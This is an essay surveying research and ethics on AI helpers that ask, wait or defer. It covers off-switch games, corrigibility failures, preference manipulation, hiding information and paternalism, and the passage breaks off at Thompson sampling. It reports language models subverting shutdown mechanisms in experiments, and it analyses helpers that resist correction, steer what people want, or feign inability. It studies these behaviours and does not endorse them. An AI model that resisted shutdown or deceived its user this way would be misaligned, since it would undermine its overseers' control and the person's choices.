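People don't seem to weigh up every question as carefully as REVOIR does. Tsvilodub and colleagues explained the results of their bar experiment with a model in two stages. The bartender first decides whether to ask what the customer wants, and only if she doesn't ask does she choose an answer. The probability that she asks is

P(ask) = 1 / (1 + exp(−τ · (r − c)))

Here r is the expected regret of her best available answer, and τ is how sharply she responds to r. The regret at which she is equally likely to ask or answer is c, which can be read as the penalty for asking. The average fitted values were τ = 3.6 and c = 0.18. A complete answer lost 0.32 of its value if the drinks list was long and 0.11 if it was short.

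A bartender with no idea what the customer wants does best to recite the whole list. With the long list, r is then 0.32 and the formula predicts that she will ask 62% of the time. With the short list, r is 0.11 and the figure is 44%. If she is 83% sure what the customer wants and the list is long, naming only the likely drinks is better, which lowers r to 0.17 and the figure to 49%. With the short list, reciting everything is still best, so the figure stays at 44%.

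In the formula, the chance of asking rises only gradually with regret, so an assistant that copied people would ask many needless questions. The formula gives a 34% chance of asking even when regret is zero, although none of the experimental conditions had regret that low.

Their second experiment, about carrying out instructions, also fits the idea of two stages. A third possible meaning made people no more likely to ask than a second had, but it did make them less willing to act. Willingness to act fell by about 26 points out of 100 when an instruction had a second possible meaning, and by another 8 when it had a third.

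Tsvilodub and colleagues didn't vary how much trouble it was to ask, so they could only estimate c from people's choices. A person may also avoid asking for fear of looking incompetent to a boss, they note, but that reason doesn't apply to a program.

### What a question costs

Researchers have begun to measure how much effort it takes to answer an assistant's questions. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rate how hard each question was to read and whether it was worth asking. Their measure adds a penalty for bad questions. When two conversations contained the same number of questions, the measure matched human judgments of which took more effort 75% of the time.

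Zhang and colleagues then limited eight language models to one to three questions in four kinds of customer service. The limit lowered the effort by 36% to 73%, and the models kept 86% to 94% of the reward they had earned with unlimited questions. Checking each question against what the person had already said reduced the effort by another 13%, with little loss of reward. For the same effort, the most efficient models gained more than twice as much from their questions as the others.

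This measure covers the effort of replying but not the interruption to whatever else the person was doing. A two-word reply may take only a second and still make someone lose her place in a contract she is reading. In the tests of REVOIR, the penalty for a question was either fixed or based on the number of words, and Dong and colleagues' method applies the same penalty to every question, so neither assistant could take into account whether it was a good time to interrupt.

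Horvitz had already tried to address timing in LookOut. Records of several people's behaviour showed that the longer a message was, up to a point, the longer they spent on it before opening the calendar. LookOut therefore waited longer before offering help with long messages. It could also learn an individual's timing by watching them. These observations show when people were ready for help, but they don't measure how much an interruption at another moment would have disrupted them.

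Questions can also make people less careful. Zheng and colleagues gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock and arranging its installation. Half the participants first answered two questions about their preferences. Everyone then received three prepared answers, two of which broke a stated requirement. For example, one lock would take two weeks to arrive, although the instructions required installation within one.

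| | No questions | After two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reading the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt the assistant understood them better, though they didn't report trusting it more in general. At these rates, people would accept more faulty answers than before unless asking reduced the number of faulty answers by a quarter.

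Some of the extra acceptance was probably reasonable. After the questions, the answers matched the preferences people had just given, but without questions the experimenters picked those details at random, so people had more reason to want changes. People who hadn't answered questions also pointed out the fault more often, in 38% of faulty answers compared with 30%, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

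There was a clearer difference among the people who did answer questions, who pointed out 37% of the faults in parts of the assistant's answer that it hadn't asked about, but only 23% of the faults in parts it had asked about. Someone who had just said she would install the lock herself, for example, was apparently less likely to notice that it would arrive too late.

REVOIR assumes that the more confident the assistant is about what a person means, the less likely she is to correct it, because its answer is more likely to satisfy her. But she may also say nothing because the assistant's question has reassured her and she hasn't checked the answer, which is a problem for an assistant that relies on corrections.

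## What if the helper misjudges the person, or changes what the person wants?

A helper that relies on corrections has to leave the person free to make them. In the calculations so far, it has a reason to do so only if it thinks she might know better. If it is sure what she wants, it sees no value in asking her, pausing or obeying an order to stop, even when it is wrong. A helper can also change the person's preferences while it learns them, or hide things from her to see how she responds.

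### The off-switch game

Switching a helper off is the bluntest correction a person can make. In the game that Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) analysed in *The Off-Switch Game*, a robot is considering an action that is worth U to a person. It can:

- act at once, leaving her no chance to stop it;
- tell her its plan and wait, so that she can either allow it or switch the robot off;
- switch itself off, which is worth 0.

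Suppose a helper wants to clear out someone's cupboard. It thinks there is a 0.8 probability that this is worth 10 to her and a 0.2 probability that it is worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If she always decides correctly, letting her decide has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8, because she will stop the helper whenever clearing the cupboard would be a mistake. Her decision is an observation like any other, and its value of information is 8 − 4 = 4.

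Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot never loses by waiting for a perfectly rational person, and that it gains if it thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. But real people make mistakes. If she decides wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 8(1 − e) − 4e, or 8 − 12e, which is more than 4 only if e is below one third. That limit falls quickly as the helper becomes more confident:

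| Helper's confidence that she wants the cupboard cleared | Acting at once | Waiting, if she never errs | Waiting is better if her error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | never better |

Ignoring a person can be sensible if the helper's confidence is justified. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not show the toddler a big red off switch. But suppose the helper is 99% confident that its action is good when it should be only 80% confident, and the owner makes mistakes 10% of the time. The helper calculates that acting is worth 9.7 and waiting 8.9, so it acts. Acting is actually worth 4 on average, while waiting would have been worth 6.8.

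If the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, its gain from waiting is

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(correction)

Here π(U) is the probability that she allows an action worth U, and π′(U) is how quickly that probability rises as the action gets better. P(correction) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if interruptions came at random. The first term can make up for this loss, but only if the robot is uncertain and her decisions depend on what is good for her.

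Designers could make a robot more uncertain than its evidence justifies, but that would make it less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more likely to wait but lowered that value, and the loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

### Errors that learning can't fix

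A robot usually has to learn about a person from the same orders it may decide to ignore. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a repeated game in which the person gives an order each round and the robot chooses whether to follow it. They proved that if the robot has a correct model of the person, acting on the preferences it infers serves her at least as well as always obeying, and better if she sometimes gives bad orders. The robot obeys less as it learns, until it follows only the orders that are best for her.

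The result can reverse if the helper's model leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose a helper thinks that only the date and the client matter in filing, but the owner also cares which papers are confidential. Her orders to lock some away will look like mistakes to the helper, and it may overrule them. In simulations, a robot whose model lacked some relevant features was less obedient than it should have been, and it could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot whose model had irrelevant extra features was more obedient than necessary but still gained the full advantage in the end. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring toward a model that is too complex rather than too simple.

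In another test, the robot obeyed the first ten orders as a trial period. For each order, it checked whether it would have chosen the same action based on the preferences that best explained that order alone. If it often wouldn't have, its model was probably missing something, so it kept obeying. This improved results for robots whose models were missing features and didn't hurt the others in the long run. However, the robot also carries out any mistaken orders the person gives during the trial.

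The check doesn't catch every error. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a system that treats two different actions as one. For example, a program might not distinguish archiving a file from deleting it. After watching the owner archive files, it could conclude that it predicts her perfectly and start deleting files.

In Carey's main example, a helper chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and only the person knows which. In 10% of cases, a programming error flips the sign, so the helper calculates 2 + 52θ instead. The risky action then looks better whatever θ is, so nothing the person says about θ can change the helper's choice. In 5% of cases the error occurs and θ is 1, and the resulting loss of 50 lowers the average by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the average is negative whatever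 the person does. Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty helper expects to gain by ignoring it.

Suppose the programmers instead force the helper to stop on command. The person can then order the safe action first, and order a shutdown if the helper takes the risky one. A working helper earns 1 and a faulty one 0, for an average of 0.9. But a faulty helper may find a way to avoid the off switch. If the programmers try to prevent this with a large reward for shutting down, even a working helper will shut down and do nothing useful. If the reward only equals what the helper expects to lose by shutting down, even a tiny benefit from avoiding the switch will lead the helper to avoid it.

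Carey recommends a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately and that the helper has no reason to damage or remove. The module should work even if the reward function, the prior or the list of actions is wrong. Carey thinks such a design is feasible but does not provide one.

### When there is nothing left to learn

A helper that starts out suitably uncertain becomes more certain as it learns, so it has less reason to accept correction. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, explains this objection using an AI that considers three goals equally likely. The AI starts to pursue the first goal, sees its programmers approaching the off switch, and infers that the correct goal must be the second or the third.

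Suppose a compromise between those two goals would be worth 5 whichever goal is right, while people would achieve 7 if they switched off the AI and did the job themselves. The AI should then let them switch it off. But if it could avoid being switched off, watch people until it knew which goal was right, and then achieve 10, an AI that foresees this has a reason to resist even while it is uncertain.

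Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged this gap. In their game, the robot can learn about the person's preferences only from her decision about the switch. With another source of information, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide whether to act. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on what other sources the agent has and whether its confidence is justified.

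Designers can't solve the problem by making the AI believe that it has nothing to learn from people. The AI defers to people only if it expects them to act on the right goal, and then their behaviour shows which goal that is. An AI that can't learn any more will act on the average of the remaining possible goals, as if it were certain.

Losing the motive to defer does no harm if the helper is right about what the person wants. The Arbital article accepts that an AI whose learning reliably led to people's true values would not need correcting. The objection matters because nobody knows how to guarantee this. Evidence cannot fix a model that lacks the relevant features or has the wrong sign, and the helper will be most confident when it no longer responds to correction.

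*Human Control* (2023) gives four conditions that together ensure an assistance-game helper shuts down whenever an attentive person would ask it to: the helper knows the hidden facts that bear on the decision, it knows everything the person has observed, it can carry out a shutdown, and the person never requests an unnecessary one. A helper working for a stranger could hardly count on any of these except its ability to shut down.

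### Options a person can't rank

The way a helper collects a person's preferences may also lead it to misjudge how reliable she is. Developers often train language models on people's choices between two answers, and usually require people to pick one. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) showed in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that forcing a choice can make a rational person look erratic.

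Suppose one filing system is faster and another is neater, and the owner values both but has no fixed way to trade speed against neatness. Made to choose, she may pick the fast system on Monday and the neat one on Tuesday. A helper that assumes she ranks everything on a single scale will treat one of these choices as a mistake. In the off-switch game, a helper that is certain of its own judgement won't wait for a decision from someone who makes mistakes.

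As a remedy, Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people answer that neither option is better and having the helper learn several scales of value. They proved that, with these changes, deferring to a rational person is never clearly worse than the alternatives, even if the helper has no uncertainty. But if the person really makes mistakes, a helper without uncertainty still does better by overriding her. In 1,000 simulated games, a program that kept only its best estimate of the person's preferences never deferred, while programs that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did. Benavoli and colleagues expect a helper with several scales to be less certain and so to defer more often, which means interrupting the person more.

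If deferring takes any effort, a helper without uncertainty won't defer even to someone who never errs. For shutdown, Benavoli and colleagues therefore propose a rule that doesn't depend on uncertainty. The helper first compares actions by how well they comply with the person's shutdown instruction, and considers their usefulness only to break ties.

A large bonus for compliance would not have the same effect. With a bonus of 100 and tasks worth 10 each, a helper that could finish eleven tasks by ignoring the instruction would ignore it. An infinite bonus would make every obedient action look equally good, so the helper couldn't tell which ones were useful.

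Under strict priority, the helper must obey even a mistaken order to shut down, however much good it was about to do. Benavoli and colleagues think this is manageable because the instruction is clear and people can prepare for the consequences, as when a pilot takes over from an autopilot. They think vaguer or riskier duties are harder to handle. A strict rule against killing might stop a robot from driving at all, since every trip carries some risk. They leave open how to build such a system.

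*The Veto Variable* describes another proposal, by Thornley, for an agent that has no preference between running for a longer and a shorter time. That agent wouldn't need to be uncertain about its goal to accept a shutdown.

Language models have also resisted shutdown in experiments by Schlatter and others, which Benavoli and colleagues cite. Models including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to complete a task. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, even though developers intend the system prompt to take precedence over other instructions. These models were not built as assistance-game helpers, so the experiments don't show whether uncertainty about preferences would have changed their behaviour.

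### Choosing what to learn

A helper that learns while it acts may also be able to influence what it learns. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, give the example of a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Banking is the easier goal to satisfy, so it scores 10 and medicine scores 1. What the child's choice of parent does depends on what the parents would say:

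| What the parents would say | Effect of choosing a parent | Name for the learning process |
|---|---|---|
| Both would give the same answer, equally likely to be either | Reveals a settled fact | Uninfluenceable |
| Each answer is equally likely to be either, independently of the other | Can change the answer but not its probability | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother would say banker, the father doctor | Determines the answer | Riggable |

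In the last case, the child will ask the mother and score 10. If reaching her reduced the score by 1, the child would still ask her, because 9 is better than the 1 from asking the father. Yet giving up that point is a pure loss for both a banker and a doctor. The child does it only to control which goal it ends up with.

A process is unriggable if the reward function that the agent will learn is the same on average whatever it does. To be uninfluenceable, it must also satisfy

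P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

where R is a reward function, h is everything the agent has done and seen, and the sum runs over the possible environments μ. The environment alone settles how likely each R is, and the agent's experience only helps it work out which environment it is in.

A chess example shows why the weaker condition isn't enough. A coin toss decides whether a program plays white or black, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the program can change its goal to having the other side win. The goal is still equally likely to be a white win or a black win, so the process is unriggable. But the program will make the change, because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

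The standard assistance game meets the stricter condition, because θ is drawn at random before play begins and the helper can't change it. A real helper may not meet it if its designers treat whatever the person says as the definition of what she wants. The helper could then ask, "Shall I keep your desk clear, as most people prefer?" and, if she agreed, score well by doing the easy job it had suggested.

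Armstrong and colleagues present a "counterfactual" method that can make any learning process uninfluenceable. Roughly, the helper pursues the goal it would have learned if it had followed a fixed default policy, so asking the person a leading question no longer changes that goal. But the helper has to estimate what she would have said in a conversation that never took place, and its model of her may be wrong.

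### Preferences that change

Preferences can change even if the helper asks its questions fairly. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe a woman named Alice who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future requests for junk food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. The assistant knows what she wanted earlier and what she wants now, so learning more about either won't settle which request to follow.

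Carroll and colleagues model changing preferences by letting θ vary over time, partly in response to what the helper does. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He rates the first exposure at −100, but it makes him a believer, and he rates each later exposure at +100. Over ten steps, a system that scores each step by his preferences at the time earns −100 + 9 × 100 = 800 by converting him. They argue that recommender systems trained on clicks over time have roughly this objective.

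Changing what a person wants can resemble holding back to learn, with a loss at the start and a gain later. Suppose an owner likes her papers sorted by client, and the helper earns 6 a day by doing this. A bare desk is worth nothing to her now, but after five days she would get used to it and value it at 10 a day. Over thirteen days, sorting by client earns 78, while clearing the desk every day earns 80. A helper that kept her desk bare for five days could call this an experiment, and her later approval would seem to confirm that it had worked.

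One safeguard is to judge the system's actions by the preferences the person had at the start. The system would then leave Bob alone. But if he already believed in conspiracy theories at the start, it would show them to him forever, even if he would otherwise have lost interest. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. They also imagine a therapy chatbot that learns a patient's initial preferences and keeps encouraging the unhealthy thoughts he first endorsed, even though he was about to question them.

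Another safeguard is to make the helper plan less far ahead, so that it has less time to benefit from changing what someone wants. This prevents some kinds of influence but can encourage others. A helper that ignores the future also has no reason to hold back and learn.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives for a helper whose actions can change preferences. Each either allowed influence that people might not want or was so cautious that doing nothing was often the only acceptable action. They doubt that any formula can separate good influence from bad, because the same numbers can describe both. Bob's figures would also fit someone who hates his first piano lesson and comes to love playing. Still, they note that people help one another acceptably without a general theory of which preferences count when someone changes.

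### Hiding something to see what she does

A helper can also interfere with what a person sees to learn from her response, without changing her preferences. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) proved in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* that this can be the best policy for a helper whose only aim is to serve her. This can happen when she chooses based on immediate results and doesn't consider what her choices teach the helper.

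For example, suppose someone chooses her own lunch today and a helper will buy it for the next four days. The helper doesn't know whether she prefers ham or cheese sandwiches. Her favourite is worth 10 to her and the other 5. Today's ham is a day old, which makes it worth 6 less, and it has a label saying so. If she sees the label, she will take the cheese whichever she prefers, and the helper will learn nothing. If the helper removes the label, she will take her favourite. Someone who likes ham then gets a stale sandwich worth 4 instead of a cheese one worth 5, but the helper knows what to buy for the next four days. If both preferences are equally likely, the average total over the five days is 47 without the label and 37.5 with it.

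Emmons and colleagues showed that this motive disappears if the person plays optimally. Someone who likes ham would then take the stale sandwich even with the label in place, because she knows that the helper is watching and that her choice will affect four more lunches. The total is again 47, so the helper gains nothing by hiding the label. However, this requires her to choose her lunch to show the helper what she likes, and the helper to interpret her choice that way.

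They also showed that the motive disappears if she can simply tell the helper what she prefers. She can then say that she likes ham and eat the fresh cheese sandwich today, which raises the average total to 47.5, minus the trouble of answering. Under either condition, the helper may still interfere for other reasons. Emmons and colleagues proved that the best helper must sometimes interfere with what a person observes, even when that person plays optimally, and that random errors in the person's choices can create another motive to interfere.

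## May a helper withhold help for the person's own later benefit?

A helper that takes the label off a stale ham sandwich, as in the last example, can leave the person better off over the five days. But it also tricks her into eating a worse lunch, and a higher average doesn't settle whether it may do that. The simplest case is when the person who waits for help is also the one who benefits later. Learning from one person in order to help others raises further problems.

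### The case for waiting

In the earlier desk example, a helper was 70% sure that the owner wanted layout A. Over ten days, acting on its guess would earn 40 on average, and watching for a day first would earn 90. The owner loses a day of help, but she also gets the benefit of the wait. A defender of the helper can add that she would agree to the wait if she knew the figures, just as people let a tailor measure them before cutting the cloth.

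These averages combine two very different outcomes. If she wants A, waiting gives her 90 over the ten days instead of the 100 she would have had from the helper's guess. She gains from the wait only if she wants B, because she then gets 90 instead of losing 100. The wait is therefore like insurance. As far as the helper can tell, seven people in ten would lose 10 by waiting, and the other three would avoid being 190 worse off. Insurance is often sensible, but people usually decide for themselves whether to buy it.

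### Refusing, delaying and not offering

Suppose the owner asks the helper to file her letters, and it says no because it would learn more by watching her do it. It has refused help she requested, and so set aside her choice. If it says it will start tomorrow, it has delayed the help. If she never asked, and the helper notices the letters are out of order but leaves them alone, it has only failed to volunteer.

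Not volunteering help is usually the easiest of these to justify, because she can still ask for it. But she can only ask if she knows the help is available, and a new owner may not know that the helper can file. How serious a delay is depends on when she needs the work, and a delay past that point has the same effect as a refusal.

Sometimes the person's own wishes make it right to withhold help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Principle of Beneficence in Applied Ethics* describes a consensus in law and ethics that doctors do no wrong by withholding treatment that a patient has validly refused, even if it would keep her alive. This doesn't justify a helper holding back to learn what a person wants, because the helper made that decision itself.

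### When aid is due at once

Suppose the owner collapses at her desk. The helper doesn't know which hospital she prefers, and it might find out by waiting to see whether she comes round. Obviously it should call an ambulance. The same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives an influential account of when one person has an obligation to help another:

- the other person risks a significant loss of, or damage to, a basic interest;
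- the help is necessary to prevent this;
- the help is likely to work;
- helping carries no significant risk, cost or burden for the helper, and the benefit outweighs whatever burden there is.

What the helper could learn by waiting doesn't affect whether it may withhold help. The helper also can't count losing that information as a burden on itself, because the information matters only for the help it would give the person later.

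One reply is that few requests are emergencies. *Distributive justice and beneficence* distinguishes a duty of rescue, which binds everyone, from a looser duty to do a substantial amount for people in need over one's life. People have discretion over how and when they fulfil the looser duty. Tidying a desk is not a rescue, so the helper might claim the same discretion.

However, that discretion suits a passer-by better than someone with a job to do. The philosopher Bernard Gert denied that there is a general duty to benefit others, but he accepted duties that come with a professional role. A secretary can't leave the post unopened just because a stranger could. The job does allow some time to learn it, and spending a morning watching can be part of doing the work well, provided nothing is due that morning. The helper can also get on with anything the owner would want in any case, as the robot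 did when it made the pie crust before Alice came home.

Some duties to help are weak enough to allow a short pause. The encyclopedia's example is a stranger with a mild disability who is trying to get through a very heavy door. A helper who waits a second to see whether the stranger reaches for the handle may be considerate, because she may prefer to open it herself. She can also ask for help at any moment, unlike the owner on the floor.

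### Deciding for her

Even when nothing is urgent, a helper that makes someone wait for her own good may be treating her like a child. Gerald Dworkin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, suggests that a person acts paternalistically by doing or omitting something if:

- it interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy;
- she has not consented;
- the only reason for it is a belief that it will improve her welfare or otherwise serve her interests.

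Withholding help for the owner's later benefit meets the last condition, and it meets the second if the helper hasn't asked her. It is less clear whether it interferes with her liberty. An earlier essay by Dworkin (1972), also called *Paternalism*, starts from John Stuart Mill's principle that self-protection is the only ground for interfering with what someone does, but a helper that does nothing leaves the owner free to arrange the desk herself.

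In the encyclopedia, Dworkin considers a father who distrusts his daughter's judgement about money and leaves her share to another child to spend on her behalf. The daughter had no legal claim to the money, so the father doesn't seem to have interfered with her liberty. By the same reasoning, a neighbour who declines to tidy the desk doesn't interfere with the owner's liberty. An assistant the owner pays is in a different position, because the owner has a claim to its work.

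The helper can also reply that it isn't claiming to know best. Suber (1999) points out in *Paternalism* that paternalists suppose they can make the wiser decision, whereas this helper is waiting because the owner knows more about her desk than it does. That is a fair answer about the layout, but the helper is still relying on its own judgement about whether better help next week is worth no help today. She may be about to change offices, or may hate the mess. The helper has assumed how much she minds waiting, which is also one of her preferences.

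What a helper conveys by waiting may matter as much as the wait itself. Cornell (2015), in *A Third Theory of Paternalism*, argues that paternalism is wrong in the way an insult is, because it implies that the person can't make good judgements about her own affairs. A helper implies this if it says "You'll thank me for this later", but not if it says "I don't know yet how you like your papers", even if she waits just as long in both cases.

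A request also gives the helper a reason to act, beyond the evidence about θ that it provides in an assistance game. In *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*, Groll (2012) describes respecting someone's will about his own good as doing what he wills because he wills it. If the owner says "Start now", the helper has a reason to start, even if it has calculated that she would be better off waiting.

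Joel Feinberg's "soft paternalism" allows people to step in when someone may not be acting voluntarily or may not know the facts, but requires them to respect that person's choice once it is voluntary and informed. Mill's example is a man about to cross a damaged bridge. If nobody can make him understand the danger, a soft paternalist would hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about it. A helper told to shred a box of old letters could likewise pause if it found a passport among them and tell the owner. If she still wants everything shredded, the helper should shred it all.

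This doesn't cover the ordinary case, though. In the bridge example, the doubt is about what the man knows, but the owner of the desk may know exactly what she wants, and only the helper is unsure.

Philosophers disagree about whether paternalism can ever be justified, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on beneficence lists four conditions that almost all of them consider the minimum for justifying it. The person must face a substantial, preventable harm or loss of benefit. The action must be likely to prevent it. The action's expected benefits must outweigh its risks. It must also restrict her autonomy less than any alternative that would work. A silent day of watching might meet the first three conditions if a wrong layout would do enough harm, but it fails the fourth whenever the helper could have asked her instead.

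### What she would agree to

A defender of waiting can answer that a well-informed person would have agreed to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on paternalism explains that some philosophers justify paternalism this way. For instance, we might all accept compulsory seat belts because we know we tend to undervalue future benefits.

The argument has a problem in the desk example. A well-informed owner presumably knows which layout she wants, so she would have no reason to agree to a day's wait. She would tell the helper and get the right layout from the first morning, worth 100 over the ten days. The defender therefore has to imagine someone who knows the helper's probabilities but doesn't know which layout she wants or can't express it. Some people are in that position, including those who have only just got a desk and those with severe dementia. With anyone else, the helper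 could have asked instead of relying on imagined agreement.

It is also too easy to imagine that people would agree to have help withheld. The entry on beneficence warns against crediting someone with a hidden value that contradicts what she does, because an informed and competent person's choices are generally the best evidence of her values. If a helper's owner has just asked it to begin, it has little basis for saying that she would really rather wait.

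Asking her permission for every pause could interrupt her more than the pauses would help, but she can consent once, in advance. When she hires the helper, she might tell it to spend the first week watching and to speak up if anything looks urgent. This is actual consent, even though she won't know about each pause as it happens. But it covers only the kinds of consequences she could foresee, such as a few slow mornings, and not a lost contract.

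### Pretending to be unable

A helper that wants to see how the owner files might pretend that it doesn't know how to file. This can harm her more than openly withholding the same help, because she can't object to a wait she doesn't know about, or mention that she needs the letters by noon. She might stay late to do the work or pay someone else to do it. She may also never ask for filing again, and so miss the better help that was supposed to make up for the wait.

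People often tell lies of this sort with good intentions. Stokke's *Paternalistic Lying and Deception* describes a teacher who overpraises a student's philosophical abilities in the hope that she will work harder. The helper instead understates its own abilities. A helper can also deceive without lying, by working so slowly that the owner gives up and does the job while the helper watches.

Telling her about the observation can sometimes spoil it, because people may behave differently when they know someone is watching. But pretending can spoil it too. If she thinks the helper can't cope with three colour-coded sets of folders, she may settle for a single pile, and the helper will learn what she puts up with rather than what she likes.

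Disclosure may also do less damage than a helper expects. The encyclopedia's entry on paternalism cites a 2014 study of end-of-life care, in which a default option influenced people just as much when they knew someone had chosen it for its effect. Choosing a default differs from watching someone work, so the study supports this point only weakly.

A wait can be unacceptable even when the helper is open about it. Cornell compares two husbands of a woman who works too much. One arrives at her office on a Friday, tells her he has had her meetings rescheduled, and takes her sailing over her mild protests. The other always leaves the choice to her, but he sometimes hides her BlackBerry and is slow to pass on messages from work. Cornell finds the second husband more objectionable, although he uses less force.

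Cornell doesn't think that secrecy is the basic problem. If a cafeteria put up signs saying it had arranged its food to encourage healthy choices, people would still find this paternalistic. A helper that told its owner every morning that it was withholding help for her own good would be honest, but she would probably still want to get rid of it.

### A prompter for washing hands

Some people can't readily say what help they need. In *The COACH prompting system to assist older adults with dementia through handwashing*, Mihailidis, Boger and colleagues (2008) tested a program that guides people through five steps: turning on the water, using soap, rinsing, turning off the water and drying their hands. A camera tracks the person's hands and the towel. The program keeps estimating which steps the person has done, how severe their dementia is and how well they respond to prompts. It can give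 a brief spoken prompt, a more detailed one or one with a video, or call a caregiver.

The program can also do nothing and keep watching, which gives the person a chance to carry on by herself and shows whether she needs help. The program is a POMDP, like the helpers in earlier sections, but it mostly learns what she can do rather than what she wants.

Six residents of a care home in Toronto each took part in 40 sessions, 20 with the program and 20 without. The table shows how often the program prompted them when they needed a prompt and when they didn't.

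| | Program prompted | Program stayed quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Person had made a mistake or was stuck | 147 | 18 |
| Person was doing fine | 152 | 433 |

More than half of the prompts were unnecessary. Many told people to use soap when they had already finished washing. One woman would ask what she had done, and then tell the program to shut up. When the program failed to prompt someone who needed it, that person usually couldn't finish alone, even if the later prompts were right. Mihailidis and colleagues thought missed prompts frustrated people less than unnecessary ones did, though missed prompts more often led to a call to the caregiver.

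Five of the six had moderate dementia. With the program, they completed an average of 4.9 steps without a caregiver's help, compared with 4.4 without it, and the caregiver had to step in 0.6 times per session instead of 1.7. The sixth, who had severe dementia, completed about one more step on her own but needed the caregiver as often as before.

The prompts probably account for only part of the improvement. In about 100 sessions with the program, the five people with moderate dementia completed 25 steps in response to a correct prompt, or about a quarter of a step per session. That is roughly half of the gain. The caregiver's absence may account for some of the rest. In sessions without the program, she stayed in the room and prompted people whenever she thought it necessary. In sessions with it, she watched from the hallway and came in only if the program called her or she was worried about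 the person.

Mihailidis and colleagues suggest something similar about how long the program waits. People sometimes resumed the task after a pause of a few seconds, which may be longer than most caregivers would wait. But the program could also wait too long, letting someone take several wrong steps before correcting her. This evidence comes from very few people. The review *Use of the physical environment to support everyday activities for people with dementia* found only two studies of such a prompter, one with eight participants and the other with six.

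These pauses are fairly easy to justify ethically. Substitute decision makers had given written consent, waiting a few seconds at a sink does little harm, and the caregiver could step in. One participant's case is harder to judge. She regularly skipped the soap, and when the program prompted her to use it, she often said, "No thank you, I don't want to." She did use it when the caregiver told her to. Mihailidis and colleagues counted her as ignoring the prompts, but a helper that holds back so that someone can act for herself also has to consider whether a refusal like hers is a decision.

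### Withholding the answer from a student

Teachers hold back for a different reason. A student who gets too much help can finish the exercise without learning anything, though one who gets too little stays stuck. Researchers who build tutoring software call this tradeoff the assistance dilemma. Cognitive Tutors, programs that hundreds of schools have used, made students wait for the final hint, which gives away the answer. The developers hoped students would ask for it less and learn more, but the delay seems to have come into use before anyone had tested it. Some experiments suggest that a moderate amount of help teaches more than a lot or a little, but they don't show how to predict the right amount for a given student.

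A tutor withholds an answer so that the student will learn, and would still do so even if the tutor knew everything about her, whereas a helper that was waiting only to learn someone's preferences would start work as soon as it knew them.

Someone who signs up for algebra lessons has consented to a tutor who won't do her exercises for her. The owner of the desk hasn't agreed to anything like that, so the helper can't excuse unfiled letters by saying that the owner is getting better at filing. The same person may want to understand how a spreadsheet formula works on Monday, but on Friday she might need the total within ten minutes. A tutor that can't tell whether she wants a lesson should ask her.

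### When she can end the wait

Suppose the helper tells the owner that it would like to watch her work today, but that it can start now if she prefers. If she knows which layout she wants, she can say so and have it this morning, so the seven people in ten who would have gained nothing by waiting no longer lose a day. If she hasn't made up her mind, she can let the helper watch. The helper can be much less sure that waiting is right, because she can correct its mistake.

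She can end the wait only if the helper has told her that it is waiting and she can easily speak up. If she is on the phone all morning, she may not get the chance. Ending the wait is also no use once the damage is done, for instance after the last post has gone. A helper should therefore check for deadlines before it starts to wait. It has a better reason to pause when the danger is in acting too soon, as with the letters and the shredder, but asking her will usually settle the matter faster than a day of watching.

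If the person can't end the wait herself, someone else needs to be able to end it for her. In the handwashing study, the caregiver in the hallway could go in if a participant became upset or tried to get out of the wheelchair. Without someone in the hallway, the program would have to offer help much sooner.

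## Who may be made to bear the cost of learning for others?

A person who waits while a helper learns what she wants will get better help afterward. But many helpers serve one person after another, so early users may get worse help and only later users benefit. Doctors have argued about this the longest, because someone has to be the first to receive each new treatment.

### Shifting patients towards the better treatment

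In an ordinary randomised trial, half the patients receive each treatment until the trial ends, even if one is well ahead halfway through. In 1933, William Thompson proposed instead that the share of patients who receive a treatment should match the current probability that it is the better one, a method now known as Thompson sampling.

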